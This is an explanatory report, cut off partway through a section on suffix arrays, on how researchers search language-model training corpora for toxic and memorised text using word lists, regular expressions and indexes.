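# Searching language-model training data for toxic and memorised text with word lists and regular expressions

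## What is being searched, and what counts as toxic or memorised text?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It first learns to do this during pretraining, on a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web, and Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* that there is far too much of it for people to write, label or check by hand. Researchers therefore search the corpus automatically. They look for words on a list or use regular expressions, which are compact formulas that describe a set of strings, such as every string shaped like an email address. They may also build an index first, which works roughly like the index at the back of a book.

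The answer they get depends on which version of the text they search, and on what they have decided to call toxic.

### From a web page to a training run

Before a language model can learn from a web page, the page usually has to get into Common Crawl, a public archive that a small nonprofit has kept since 2008. By mid-2023 the archive held about 9.5 petabytes. Baack, who interviewed the staff, reports that the crawler works from a database of some 25 billion addresses and fetches three to five billion of them per crawl, favouring domains that many other sites link to, directly or through a few steps. A small gardening forum may therefore never be included. Some large sites, including Facebook, block the crawler from most of their pages. Common Crawl's staff deliberately leave hate speech in the archive because people who study it need it, and they expect whoever builds a training corpus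 to clean the data.

If the forum page gets into the archive, it is stored both as raw HTML (in WARC files) and as extracted plain text (in WET files). C4, one of the oldest corpora still in use, started from the plain text, as *OpenWebMath* (2023) notes. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that the WET files kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, so they extracted the text from the HTML themselves, and small models trained on the result did better than those trained on the WET text. Leftover menus also affect searches, because a rude word in a site's menu can turn up once for every page of the site.

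The FineWeb team then put each page through the following steps:

1. They dropped pages whose web address was on a blocklist of adult sites.
2. They ran a language classifier and kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English.
3. They applied rules about quality and repetition, which left roughly 36 trillion tokens.
4. They removed near-copies within each crawl, which left 20 trillion.
5. They applied more rules about the shape of the text. One drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, so a forum thread full of one-line retorts could well vanish here, for reasons that have nothing to do with who called whom an idiot.
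6. They masked email addresses and public IP addresses, and released the remaining 15 trillion tokens.

Step 4, deduplication, affects how to interpret a count of matches. The team took every run of five words in a document (its 5-grams) and computed 112 hash values from them, in 14 buckets of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in any bucket. If *s* is the share of their combined 5-grams that both documents contain, the chance of catching the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. An insult copied into two otherwise different pages therefore stays in the corpus twice. The team also deduplicated each of the 96 crawls separately, so a page that Common Crawl fetched repeatedly can appear many times, and a thousand matches in FineWeb may come from far fewer than a thousand different pages. They had tried deduplicating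 across all crawls at once, but that left only 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models.

The last step is training. Software splits the remaining text into tokens and cuts long documents into pieces. The model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it, usually in one or a few passes over the whole corpus.

Cleaning removed about two-thirds of the English documents in the crawl used to make C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports 1.1 billion English documents in the original crawl, 395 million after every filter except a list of banned words, and 365 million after that list was applied too. Finding a passage in Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence that any particular model trained on it.

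### The corpora that recur

The same few open corpora turn up in study after study:

- **C4**, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, holds 156 billion tokens of English from the April 2019 crawl. Google's T5 model learned from it.
- **The Pile** is 825 GB of books, web pages, code and other sources, according to Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*.
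- **OpenWebText** is a public re-creation of WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes or so.
- **RedPajama** mixes several sources with web text that a classifier judged close to Wikipedia in quality. Its second version offers 84 crawls unfiltered, with labels that let users do their own filtering.
- **Dolma** is a corpus of three trillion tokens whose web portion went through both rules and classifiers for toxicity.
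- **FineWeb** is the 15-trillion-token English corpus described above.
- **FineWeb-2** starts from the pages that FineWeb's language step threw out. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, turned them into 20 terabytes of text, five billion documents in over 1,000 languages.

### What counts as toxic

Toxic text is a loose term for hateful, abusive, threatening or obscene writing, and it has no agreed definition. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), researchers use the labels toxic, hateful, offensive and abusive for effectively the same data.

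The most influential definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service for scoring short texts that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, 29 of which used it to filter training data. It found that although the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, the instructions to the people who labelled the examples accepted either one alone. It is also doubtful that toxicity drives people away, since toxic conversations on Twitter tend to draw larger reply threads than civil ones. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, after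 which nobody can rerun its scores.

A definition of toxic text has to settle whether reported insults count. Suppose a local newspaper writes: *After the match the coach called the referee "a blind idiot" and received a two-week ban.* The coach insulted the referee, and the newspaper only reported it. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard the difference is to see from the surface of a text. It compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies that rebut them, and the longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.44 words. A search for the offending phrase will often find the rebuttal along with the abuse, and informal writing often lacks the quotation marks that might have distinguished them.

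The second example comes from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025): "Someone of your background must find this task challenging." The sentence is a put-down, though it contains no rude words. *ToxiFrench* (2025) has a category for such remarks, microaggression, and a separate one for quoting without endorsement, where the newspaper's sentence would go. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) lists the lack of profanity among the things that hide implicit abuse, so a search for profanity can miss such abuse.

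Different definitions classify the two sentences differently. A list of insults finds the newspaper sentence but misses the put-down about someone's background. Hate speech, usually defined as an attack on people for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or religion, would not cover the coach's outburst even if he had posted it himself, but it might well cover the put-down. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic. Topical pages discuss something harmful without promoting it, so a news report about hate is classed as topical and stays in the corpus.

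Whether a word counts as toxic can depend on context. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of toxicity research in software engineering, describes a labelling scheme under which "dumb" is not toxic when programmers say it about their own work, which they often do.

### What counts as memorised

Memorised text is training text that a model can reproduce word for word when suitably prompted. The usual test, set out by Carlini and colleagues, splits a passage from the training corpus into a prefix and a suffix. The model is given the prefix, which is *k* tokens long, and continues it by always choosing the most probable next token. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, the suffix is "extractable with *k* tokens of context". For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.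 In their experiments, the suffix was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still builds on this split between prefix and suffix.

A model that always picks the most probable token either reproduces a passage or doesn't. In ordinary use, a model often picks its tokens partly at random, so it reproduces the passage with some probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given everything before it. A model that gives every correct token a 99% chance reproduces a 50-token passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure is about 0.5%, or one try in 194, but a hundred tries succeed at least once about 40% of the time. Some researchers therefore count a passage as memorised if it appears within *n* tries with probability at least *p*, one of several definitions in *The Landscape of Memorization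 in LLMs* (2025). Others accept near-copies that differ from the original by no more than a set number of edits.

A model can reproduce training text by guessing correctly. For example, it can finish "one, two, three, four" without having memorised any particular page. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore count a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to similar passages outside its training data. Their extreme case is a prompt that supplies a text and tells the model to repeat it. The model will repeat the text whether or not it was in the training data, so the output is not evidence of memorisation.

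### Two activities called extraction

"Extracting training data" can mean searching a corpus for passages that match a pattern or phrase, which requires no model. It can also mean trying to get a trained model to repeat passages from its training data, possibly without access to the corpus. This report mainly covers searching a corpus, and discusses prompting a model where researchers use a match in the corpus to judge what the model has memorised.

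If a search covers the whole corpus and finds no copy of an exact string, the corpus does not contain that string in that spelling. We can conclude almost nothing when a model fails to produce a passage, because a model does not memorise all of its training text, and a given prompt may not elicit text that it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues state explicitly that such a failure is not evidence of absence.

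Access to the corpus also affects how much memorised text researchers can find. An early attack on GPT-2 found only 600 memorised examples from 40 GB of training text. Carlini and colleagues, who could prompt GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with the openings of passages from The Pile, concluded that it had memorised at least 1% of that corpus. The gap between these results is very large, but it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of access because the models and corpora also differed.

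### Matches, precision and recall

A match, or hit, is any place in the corpus that fits the pattern, whether or not it is the kind of text the search is meant to find. Precision and recall measure how well a pattern works. Precision is the share of matches that are the intended kind of text, and recall is the share of all such text in the corpus that the pattern finds.

In a hypothetical set of ten documents, four are toxic: three posts that call someone an idiot, and the polite put-down about a person's background. The other six are harmless, but two of them contain the word "idiot". One is the newspaper report about the coach, and in the other a programmer calls himself an idiot. A search for "idiot" matches five documents, of which three are toxic, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%. It finds three of the four toxic documents, so its recall is 3/4, or 75%.

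Adding "background" to the list catches the put-down, so all four toxic documents match and recall is 100%. But the word also matches three more harmless documents, all job advertisements for people with a background in accounting. Four of the nine matches are now toxic, so precision falls to 44%, compared with 40% if all ten documents matched.

Precision is lower in real corpora, because toxic documents are much rarer than four in ten. If 10 documents in 1,000 are toxic, and the first pattern still finds three quarters of toxic documents and wrongly matches a third of harmless ones, it will find 7 or 8 toxic documents along with 330 harmless ones. Its precision drops to about 2%. Because precision depends on how common toxic documents are, a figure from one collection can't be assumed to hold for another.

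Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the documents that the pattern missed. Since nobody can read a million pages, Mendu and colleagues gave a language model deliberately broad instructions and had it pick about 50,000 candidates from a million random pages. They drew most of their 491-page test set from these candidates, and two experts labelled each page. The method is sensible, but a toxic page that the model missed had little chance of reaching the experts, so the test set may overstate the recall of whatever is tested on it.

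### Why people search

Some searches only document what a dataset contains. The study of C4 found large amounts of text from patents, many of them machine-translated, and nearly 34 million tokens from US military websites. Other searches are used to delete or mask the matching text, as FineWeb does with email addresses. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, list reducing bias and toxicity among the common aims of data selection, but note that people selecting pretraining data may care more about efficiency.

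A search can also help explain why a model behaves as it does. The C4 study put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model descended from T5. Each question named two people of different ethnicities and asked, for instance, which of them was a bad driver. The model tended to associate "Jewish" with good traits and "Arab" with bad ones. The study then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". This is consistent with the model having learned its bias from the corpus, but it is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on a corpus without the difference.

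Another reason to search training data is to reduce risk. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2 in German, French, Italian and Swiss German for a Swiss project to build an open model. They argue that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen the answers before users see them, but that once anyone can download the model, that protection is lost and the training data becomes the main place to deal with harmful material. Whether cleaner data makes a model safer is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment. But some material is a problem regardless of how it affects the model. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a full-text index of the training data for Apertus, another open model, notes that investigators have found child sexual abuse material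 in the training data of several models. Possessing such material is a crime in most countries.

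## How does a word list or a regular expression find a passage?

A computer stores "Idiot", "idiot" and "idiots" as three different strings of characters, so a search for one misses the other two. Search programs usually make the text more uniform first. Programmers call this normalisation, and much of what a word list finds or misses depends on it.

### Normalising, splitting and comparing

Altemir Marinas and colleagues used a fairly typical sequence when they indexed FineWeb-2:

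1. Remove any leftover HTML tags.
2. Split the text into words.
3. Turn capitals into small letters.
4. Replace accented letters with plain ones, so that "é" becomes "e".
5. Drop very common English words such as "the" and "of".
6. Cut each word down to a stem, so that "climate" and "climates" both become "climat".

The search term goes through the same steps as the text, because an unstemmed "climate" would never match "climat" in a stemmed text. The program then compares the results. The team also kept a version of the text that skips the last three steps, for searches that depend on the exact form of a word.

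Normalisation can merge words with different meanings. Lower-casing merges the name "Dick" with a vulgar noun. Removing accents turns the German "schwül" (humid) into "schwul" (gay, and often an insult), so a list containing "schwul" will also match many weather forecasts that use "schwül".

It also matters whether the program compares whole words. Here is what happens to three sentences if the list contains only the word "crap":

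| Sentence | Bare substring | Word boundaries | Stemming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your article is crap. | crap | crap | crap |
| He keeps crapping on new members. | crapping | no match | crapping |
| They scraped the floor and played craps. | scraped, craps | no match | craps |

A substring search finds "crap" anywhere, including the middle of "scraped". A search with word boundaries matches it only if no letter or digit comes directly before or after it. That removes both false matches in the third sentence, but it also misses "crapping", the only rude word in the second. Stemming reduces "crapping" and "craps" to "crap", so the search finds the second sentence again, but it also matches the dice game again. It would still miss "crappy", because the widely used Porter stemmer turns that into "crappi".

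A filter that matches substrings also finds its terms inside harmless words. Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* reports that a reader of an old computer-club archive found the sentence "Apple made the clbuttic mistake", in which a filter had replaced "ass" with "butt" inside "classic". Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, describes WordFilter, a list of about 70 terms that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote to stop Twitter bots from posting slurs by accident. It matches substrings on purpose, so it blocks "homology" and the English town of Scunthorpe. This is reasonable for a bot, which can generate another sentence, but anyone who deletes pages from a corpus this way loses harmless text.

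Word boundaries work less well outside English. German writes compounds as one word, so a whole-word search for "Idiot" misses "Vollidiot" (complete idiot). Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so the program must either match substrings or use another program to estimate where words begin and end.

The number of matches depends heavily on the choice of test. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched their Swiss German text for 53 German terms in several ways. An exact search returned an average of 15 pages per term, a search for the normalised phrase 21, a search for any one word of the phrase 210, and a fuzzy search, which tolerates small differences in spelling, 520. Part of the gap comes from how the searches handle phrases. The exact search handles only single words, so it returns nothing for a longer phrase. The any-word search for "halt die Fresse" (roughly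 "shut your trap") matches every page that contains "die", which is German for "the". Step 5 doesn't prevent this because it removes common words only in English.

### Reading a regular expression

A word list can contain only strings that somebody wrote down. That is hopeless for IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, of which the older and still common format allows about 4.3 billion. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora for them with this regular expression:

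```
(?:(?:25[0-5]|2[0-4][0-9]|[01]?[0-9][0-9]?)\.){3}(?:25[0-5]|2[0-4][0-9]|[01]?[0-9][0-9]?)
```

It looks forbidding, but it only describes four numbers from 0 to 255 with dots between them, such as 192.0.2.17. It has these parts:

- `[0-5]` is a character class. It matches any one character from a set, here a digit from 0 to 5.
- `|` separates alternatives. `25[0-5]` covers 250 to 255, `2[0-4][0-9]` covers 200 to 249, and the third alternative covers everything below 200.
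- `?` makes whatever stands before it optional, which is why `[01]?[0-9][0-9]?` can match 7, 17 or 117.
- `\.` matches a full stop. Without the backslash, a dot matches any character.
- `{3}` repeats the group before it three times, giving three numbers that each end in a dot. The rest of the pattern describes the fourth number, which has no dot after it.
- `(?:` and `)` hold a group together.

The published pattern has no word boundaries, so in "10.0.0.300", which is not a valid IP address, it matches "10.0.0.30" and leaves out the last zero. Putting `\b`, the symbol for a word boundary, at both ends would fix this, because the match would then have to end where the number ends.

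Boundaries can't fix the more common errors, in which a string has exactly the form of an IP address but is something else. The wrong matches that Elazar and colleagues list include version 10.0.0.163 of a piece of software, section 11.5.6.1 of New Jersey's administrative code, and section 8.6.2.2 of the standard that defines JavaScript. When the team checked 100 matches from C4 by hand, 56 were real addresses.

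Checking the surrounding text can remove some of these errors. The team's phone pattern matches white space followed by groups of three, three and four digits, with optional separators. It doesn't require the number to end after the tenth digit, so in the book number "ISBN 9781234567897" it matches 978-123-4567, and 978 is also an area code in Massachusetts. The team therefore added a rule that discards a match if "ISBN", "DOI" (an identifier for scholarly articles) or "#" appears within 50 characters of it.

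The rule removes many book numbers, but it misses product barcodes and ten-digit computer timestamps with no such label nearby, both of which appear among the team's wrong matches. It also wrongly discards "Phone #: 617-555-0123" because of the "#". A rule like this needs its own word boundaries, since a case-insensitive search for "doi" will otherwise match part of "doing".

The email pattern uses a negated character class. `[^\s@]+` matches one or more characters that are neither white space nor "@", so the pattern can match the text before the "@" without listing every legal character. A further rule requires a dot in the part after the "@". The software package name "remirror/ui@0.7.3" meets this rule even though it is not an email address, because its version number contains dots.

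These patterns build on work by Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), who found in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* that regular expressions suit email addresses and phone numbers because their formats are rigid. They gave up on patterns for personal names and US bank account numbers, which would have produced far too many false matches. A US bank account number is just 8 to 17 digits, so a pattern for it would also match many other numbers. Credit card numbers have a little more structure, because a formula called the Luhn algorithm computes the last digit from the others. A second program can repeat the calculation on each match and discard those that fail, though about one random string of digits in ten will still pass. The corresponding check for international bank account numbers is stricter and lets through only about one in a hundred.

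Regular expressions can also match abuse that contains no listed word. Veale notes that WordFilter will pass a sentence of the form "all [ethnicity] are [vulgarity]", since it doesn't list ordinary vulgarities. The pattern `\ball (plumbers|bakers) are (idiots|crooks)\b` matches four such sentences, two for each trade, and adding a group or an insult takes one more word. But it misses "plumbers are all idiots", and it also matches a denial such as "It is false that all plumbers are idiots."

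### Respellings and what they cost

Once people know which words a filter blocks, they start to spell them differently, as in Veale's example of "v1agra" in spam. Character classes can cover many such spellings at once. The pattern `[a@4][s$5][s$5]` has three choices in each of three places, so it matches 27 versions of "ass", including "a$$" and "4ss". It also matches the number 455, even with word boundaries added, so it would flag a report of 455 wedding guests. If the pattern must also contain at least one letter, it no longer matches 455, but a case-insensitive search still matches the A55, a main road in North Wales.

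Word boundaries can also make a pattern miss words spelled with symbols. In most regular-expression software, `\b` marks a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets something else. In " @ss ", there is no boundary between the first space and "@" because neither is one of these characters, so the pattern misses a spelling it was meant to catch. The usual fix is to replace `\b` with a requirement that no letter or digit come directly before or after the match.

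To catch an evasion such as "a.s.s", a pattern can allow spaces or full stops between letters. If it also ignores capitals, it will match the "as S" in "as S. Jones wrote".

A word list can also spell out the variants. *LDNOOBW V2*, which combines many older lists, has nearly 13,000 English entries, and its documentation attributes this to people's creativity in getting around profanity filters. Its Polish file is almost as long because it includes inflected forms, which do the job of a stemmer. Somebody has to think of each form in advance, but adding one respelling doesn't bring in 26 others.

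Fuzzy search requires the least planning. It accepts any word within one or two edits of the search term, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a letter. This works well for long words. Altemir Marinas and colleagues give the example of finding "climate" when someone has typed "cliamte", but they also note that a fuzzy search for "climat" can return "climax". Fuzzy search works much less well for short words, because one edit turns "crap" into "crab", "clap", "trap", "wrap", "crop" or "cramp".

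A regular expression can also allow for letters used in place of digits. Relativity's *Regular expression examples*, part of the documentation for a document-review product, gives phone-number patterns that accept look-alike letters such as "O", "l" and "S". It warns that the US pattern may match too much and recommends trying it on a sample first.

### Testing thousands of terms in one pass

The obvious way to apply a list of 10,000 terms is to search the text for each term in turn, which means reading the corpus 10,000 times. If all the terms are single words, an easier method is to store them in a hash table, a data structure that can be checked almost instantly for a given word, and look up each word of the text once. This method is no longer so simple if the list contains phrases or if terms must also be found inside longer words.

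Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published the standard solution in 1975. Their algorithm first arranges the terms in a tree, with one letter per step, so that terms with the same beginning share a branch. For a list containing only "crap" and "rat", one branch runs c, cr, cra, crap and the other r, ra, rat. The algorithm then gives each position in the tree a failure link, which the program follows if the next letter doesn't fit. The link leads to the longest ending of the letters just read that also begins some term, so the link from "cra" leads to "ra".

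Suppose the program now reads the word "democrat". The first four letters start no term, so it stays at the root of the tree. The next three take it to c, cr and cra. The last letter is "t", and the list has no term beginning with "crat", so the program follows the failure link to "ra", finds that "t" fits there, and reports "rat". It never had to go back and read the "r" and the "a" again. (It has also just found a rodent in a democrat. Aho–Corasick makes the search fast, but somebody still has to add the word boundaries.)

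The search is fast because each letter of the text takes the program at most one step deeper into the tree, and each failure link takes it at least one step back up. The program can't go up more often than it has gone down, so a text of *n* letters needs at most 2*n* moves, plus the time to report the matches, however many terms are on the list. A longer list takes longer to turn into a tree, but the program builds the tree only once.

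The tree with its links is an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them as each character arrives. Software can also turn regular expressions into finite automata, and can merge many patterns into one machine that reads the text once. Google's RE2 library works on this principle. Python's standard module instead tries one alternative at a time and goes back to try another when a match fails, which can be very slow. Given the pattern `(a+)+b`, where `+` means "one or more", and a text of thirty a's with no b, such a program may try all 2²⁹ (about 540 million) ways of dividing the a's into groups.

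Searching with a word list is not always much faster than using a classifier. Elazar and colleagues took 3 hours and 15 minutes to run a lexicon of toxic terms over C4 on a machine with 224 processors. A simple trained classifier took only four minutes longer.

### Where the word lists come from

Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which was used to delete pages from C4, began as a filter for autocomplete suggestions and recommendations on a stock-photo site. The company chose entries by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admits that its answer is a best guess and that the answer varies between cultures. This is a strange way to choose training data for a language model, though it is sensible for a search box, where a missing suggestion only means that the user types a few more characters.

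The list has about 400 English terms and separate files for 27 other languages and variants, including Esperanto and Klingon. According to Ecosyste.ms' statistics page for the project, *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, it was last changed in August 2024 and had 102 unresolved issues as of early 2025. *LDNOOBW V2* is presented as a successor because the original is no longer maintained. It has more than 50,000 terms in 75 languages, but the coverage is very uneven, with over 6,000 entries for Korean and 48 for Basque, and the documentation includes a request for native speakers to review the entries. A separate file holds 51 doubtful words, with labels such as "medical" or "religious".

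The Sentinel Project, a Canadian group that works to prevent genocide, launched Hatebase in 2013 to monitor hate speech that might precede violence. The group's *Hate in every language we need your help* (2018) reports over 650,000 sightings of some 1,100 terms in 90 languages. A newspaper article, Milénio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?*, puts the lexicon at more than 3,600 terms. Hatebase's entries include a region and a severity rating, so a user can treat a word as hateful in one country and harmless in another. The ratings are subjective, and Veale points to a mild old nickname for Germans that Hatebase rates as offensive as "Nazi". Hatebase was retired in 2022. People can still browse its website as an archive, but the interface that let programs query the data is deprecated, and the list is no longer updated, so it becomes more outdated each year.

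ToxTrig is an attempt to distinguish the kinds of words that other lists lump together. Xuhui Zhou, Maarten Sap and others compiled it for a 2021 paper on bias in toxicity detection, and Zhou and Sap, in *Toxic Triggers*, distribute it as a free Python package. It has three categories:

- Harmless mentions of minorities, such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim". These words are not offensive, but they often occur in text that is.
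- Possibly offensive mentions of minorities, including slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for themselves.
- Possibly offensive words that refer to no group, which are mostly ordinary swear words.

In *Negative words can be harmful*, Zhou urges people to use the categorised word list instead of the Shutterstock list, which he considers outdated and which treats "queer" as simply a bad word. He also calls word lists "fundamentally problematic", because toxicity depends on context, and defends them mainly because they are convenient for corpora of trillions of tokens. The categories at least let a researcher exclude harmless mentions, which would otherwise cause every page about Islam to be counted as toxic.

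Weaponized Word, the source of the 53 German terms, is in active use. Its *Detecting hate speech will be the most difficult thing you do today* advertises what it calls the world's largest multilingual lexicons of discriminatory, derogatory and threatening language, as part of a monitoring service for online communities. Altemir Marinas and colleagues also searched French text for 75 Weaponized Word terms and Italian text for 24. A difference in total matches between those languages may therefore reflect the length of the lists as much as the amount of toxic language in the text.

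Companies often keep their lists secret, because a published list shows people which words to avoid. Outsiders can still reconstruct one by testing words. Veale recounts that when Coca-Cola let people caption animated images in 2016, the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the company's filter and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Blocking these words makes some sense for protecting a brand from jokes, but would make no sense for finding hate speech in a corpus.

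### From a match to a verdict

Once the program has found its matches, the simplest rule is to flag every document that contains at least one. C4's filter deletes pages by this rule, and Elazar and colleagues used it to count toxic documents without deleting them.

A rule that flags any document with at least one match is more likely to flag long documents, because they have more chances to match. If each word has a probability *p* of matching the list, and we treat words as independent, a document of *n* words matches at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a typical 227-word page in C4 has about a 2% chance of matching, while a typical 4,582-word paper in peS2o, a corpus of academic articles, has a 37% chance.

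Document length probably explains an odd result in *What's in My Big Data?*. By the ToxTrig count, peS2o was the most toxic of the ten corpora, with matches in 17% of its documents. OSCAR, a corpus of ordinary web pages, had matches in only 9%, even though it has nearly four times as many offensive terms per word. OSCAR's documents are much shorter, so each one has fewer words that could match.

A second option is to delete only the sentence or line that matches. C4 uses this method to remove browser warnings, dropping any line that contains the word "JavaScript", since such lines are usually warnings. The method works less well for abuse. If the newspaper report about the football coach loses the sentence in which he calls the referee an idiot, the next sentence may say that he apologised, and a model will learn from a story that doesn't explain why. The method also keeps every sentence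 of an abusive post that contains no listed word.

A threshold on the rate of matches takes account of length. For example, a filter might delete a document only if it has more than five matches per 1,000 words. It would keep an 800-word sports report that quotes the coach once (1.25 per 1,000) and delete a 20-word post with two insults (100 per 1,000). But if the newspaper printed the same quotation in a 16-word news brief, the filter would delete the brief, because one match in 16 words is 62.5 per 1,000. It would also keep a 5,000-word forum thread with a dozen insults in a single reply, because the rate over the whole thread is only 2.4 per 1,000. A plain count, such as "at least three matches", would delete the thread and keep the brief, but it would also bring back the bias against long documents.

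The last option is to delete nothing and store the number of matches as a label. *LDNOOBW V2* recommends using its words this way, as one sign of quality among several, and cites RedPajama as an example. Whoever trains on the corpus must still choose a threshold, but they can combine the count with other information, such as a toxicity classifier's score, and they can change a bad threshold later because the text is still there.

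## How can terabytes of text be searched quickly?

The simplest way to search a corpus is to read all of it and test each document in turn. The work is easy to divide between processors because each document can be tested independently. Elazar and colleagues used this method in WIMBD, the set of tools behind *What's in My Big Data?* The program uses a technique called map-reduce, in which it splits the corpus into pieces, has each processor count the matches in its own piece, and then adds up the counts.

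The team's lexicon scan of C4 took 3 hours and 15 minutes on a rented machine with 224 processors and cost about $31. Searching for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with regular expressions took 25 minutes and cost about $4. Computing summary statistics, such as the number of documents and tokens, took six and a half minutes. This also requires reading the entire corpus, so the lexicon scan must have spent nearly all its time comparing words, and faster matching code could probably have shortened it a lot.

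The cost grows in proportion to the amount of text. C4 is about 0.84 TB. At the same speed, a lexicon scan of a petabyte (1,000 TB) would take that machine 162 days and cost about $37,000. A thousand such machines could finish in four hours for the same money, since each would run for a thousandth of the time.

Scanning is harder if nobody has listed the phrases in advance. To find the most common ten-token phrases in C4, a program has to count every distinct phrase, and there are too many to keep in memory. WIMBD converts each phrase into a number, called a hash, that determines its slot in a fixed-size table, and adds one to the count in that slot. Two phrases can share a slot, so a reported count may be too high but never too low. The most common phrases are often junk, such as ten question marks in a row, which appear about nine million times in C4.

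A scan suits a long list of terms that is ready in advance, because with a good algorithm extra terms add little to the time. It is a poor way to explore, because each new search means reading the corpus again. Somebody who searches for "idiot" and finds mostly newspaper quotations will want to try "you idiot" next, then "you complete idiot". With an index, the computer does most of the processing once, when it builds the index, and each new search then takes seconds or less. However, an index takes up disk space, and each kind supports only some kinds of search.

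### Inverted indexes

An inverted index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it, and usually also where in each document the word stands. Take three short documents:

1. The coach called the referee an idiot.
2. The referee sent the coach off.
3. What an idiot that driver is.

The entry for "coach" lists documents 1 and 2, and the entry for "idiot" lists documents 1 and 3. To find documents that contain both words, the program compares the two lists and keeps document 1. To find the phrase "an idiot", it also compares word positions. "An" comes right before "idiot" in document 1 (words 6 and 7) and in document 3 (words 2 and 3), so both documents contain the phrase. The program finds them without reading document 2.

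Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, works this way. WIMBD uses it for its search function, and Altemir Marinas and colleagues used it for their 1.5 TB of FineWeb-2. Besides searches for single words, phrases and misspellings, their system can require several terms at once and can allow gaps in a phrase. With a gap of one word, "you idiot" also matches "you complete idiot". It ranks the results with a formula called BM25, which gives a document a higher score if it contains the search terms often, if those terms are rare in the corpus, and if the document is short. The ranking helps people who want to read a few examples, but it doesn't affect a count. (By default, Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 matching documents, so anyone who needs the true total has to change that setting.)

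The team timed its searches with the Weaponized Word lists. These are the average times in milliseconds:

| Search | German (400 GB index) | French (313 GB) | Italian (196 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word of the phrase | 185 | 191 | 156 |
| Whole phrase | 87 | 193 | 71 |
| Exact single word | 177 | 107 | 109 |
| Boolean (several conditions) | 77 | 72 | 42 |
| Fuzzy | 3,463 | 2,055 | 1,175 |

According to the paper's abstract, all searches take under two seconds, but the average fuzzy search in German and French takes longer. Fuzzy searches are slow because the program has to find every indexed word within one or two edits of the search term and then combine the lists for all those words.

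The smaller differences in the table may not mean much. The Boolean searches returned the same average number of pages as the any-word searches in less than half the time, perhaps because the computer still had the relevant parts of the index in memory from an earlier search. The team also had to turn off memory mapping, a technique that speeds up access to files on disk, because of the supercomputer's settings. The same index might therefore run faster elsewhere.

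The team indexed the German text in eight parallel batches. This took about eight hours, including more than six to merge the results. The French text is smaller but took about 15 hours. The team attributes this to splitting it into only seven parts (shards), which were larger than Elasticsearch recommends.

The finished indexes are about 0.6 times the size of the source files. The same team's index of a single FineWeb crawl was about 1.7 times the size of its source. A stronger compression setting probably explains part of the difference.

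*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (the later Apertus project from the same group) scales the method up to 8.6 trillion tokens. It estimates the maximum speed at which such an index can be built. Adding a document takes two disk accesses, one after the other, at about 50 microseconds each, which allows at most 10,000 documents per second. At that rate, the five billion documents of FineWeb-2 would take almost six days, regardless of their length.

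An inverted index can find only text that remains after normalisation, so Altemir Marinas and colleagues also kept a less processed version. They tested their phrase search by looking up random passages from the Swiss German text. It should have found all of them, but it missed 1.3% of the single words. A likely reason is that the program had dropped common English words, some of which, such as "in" and "was", are also Swiss German words.

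### Suffix arrays

An index of word positions is poorly suited to finding a long passage, because the program has to combine the position lists for every word in it, and some of those lists are very long. A suffix array avoids these lists.

A suffix is the part of a text from some point to the end. The text "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Their starting positions in that order, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, form the suffix array.

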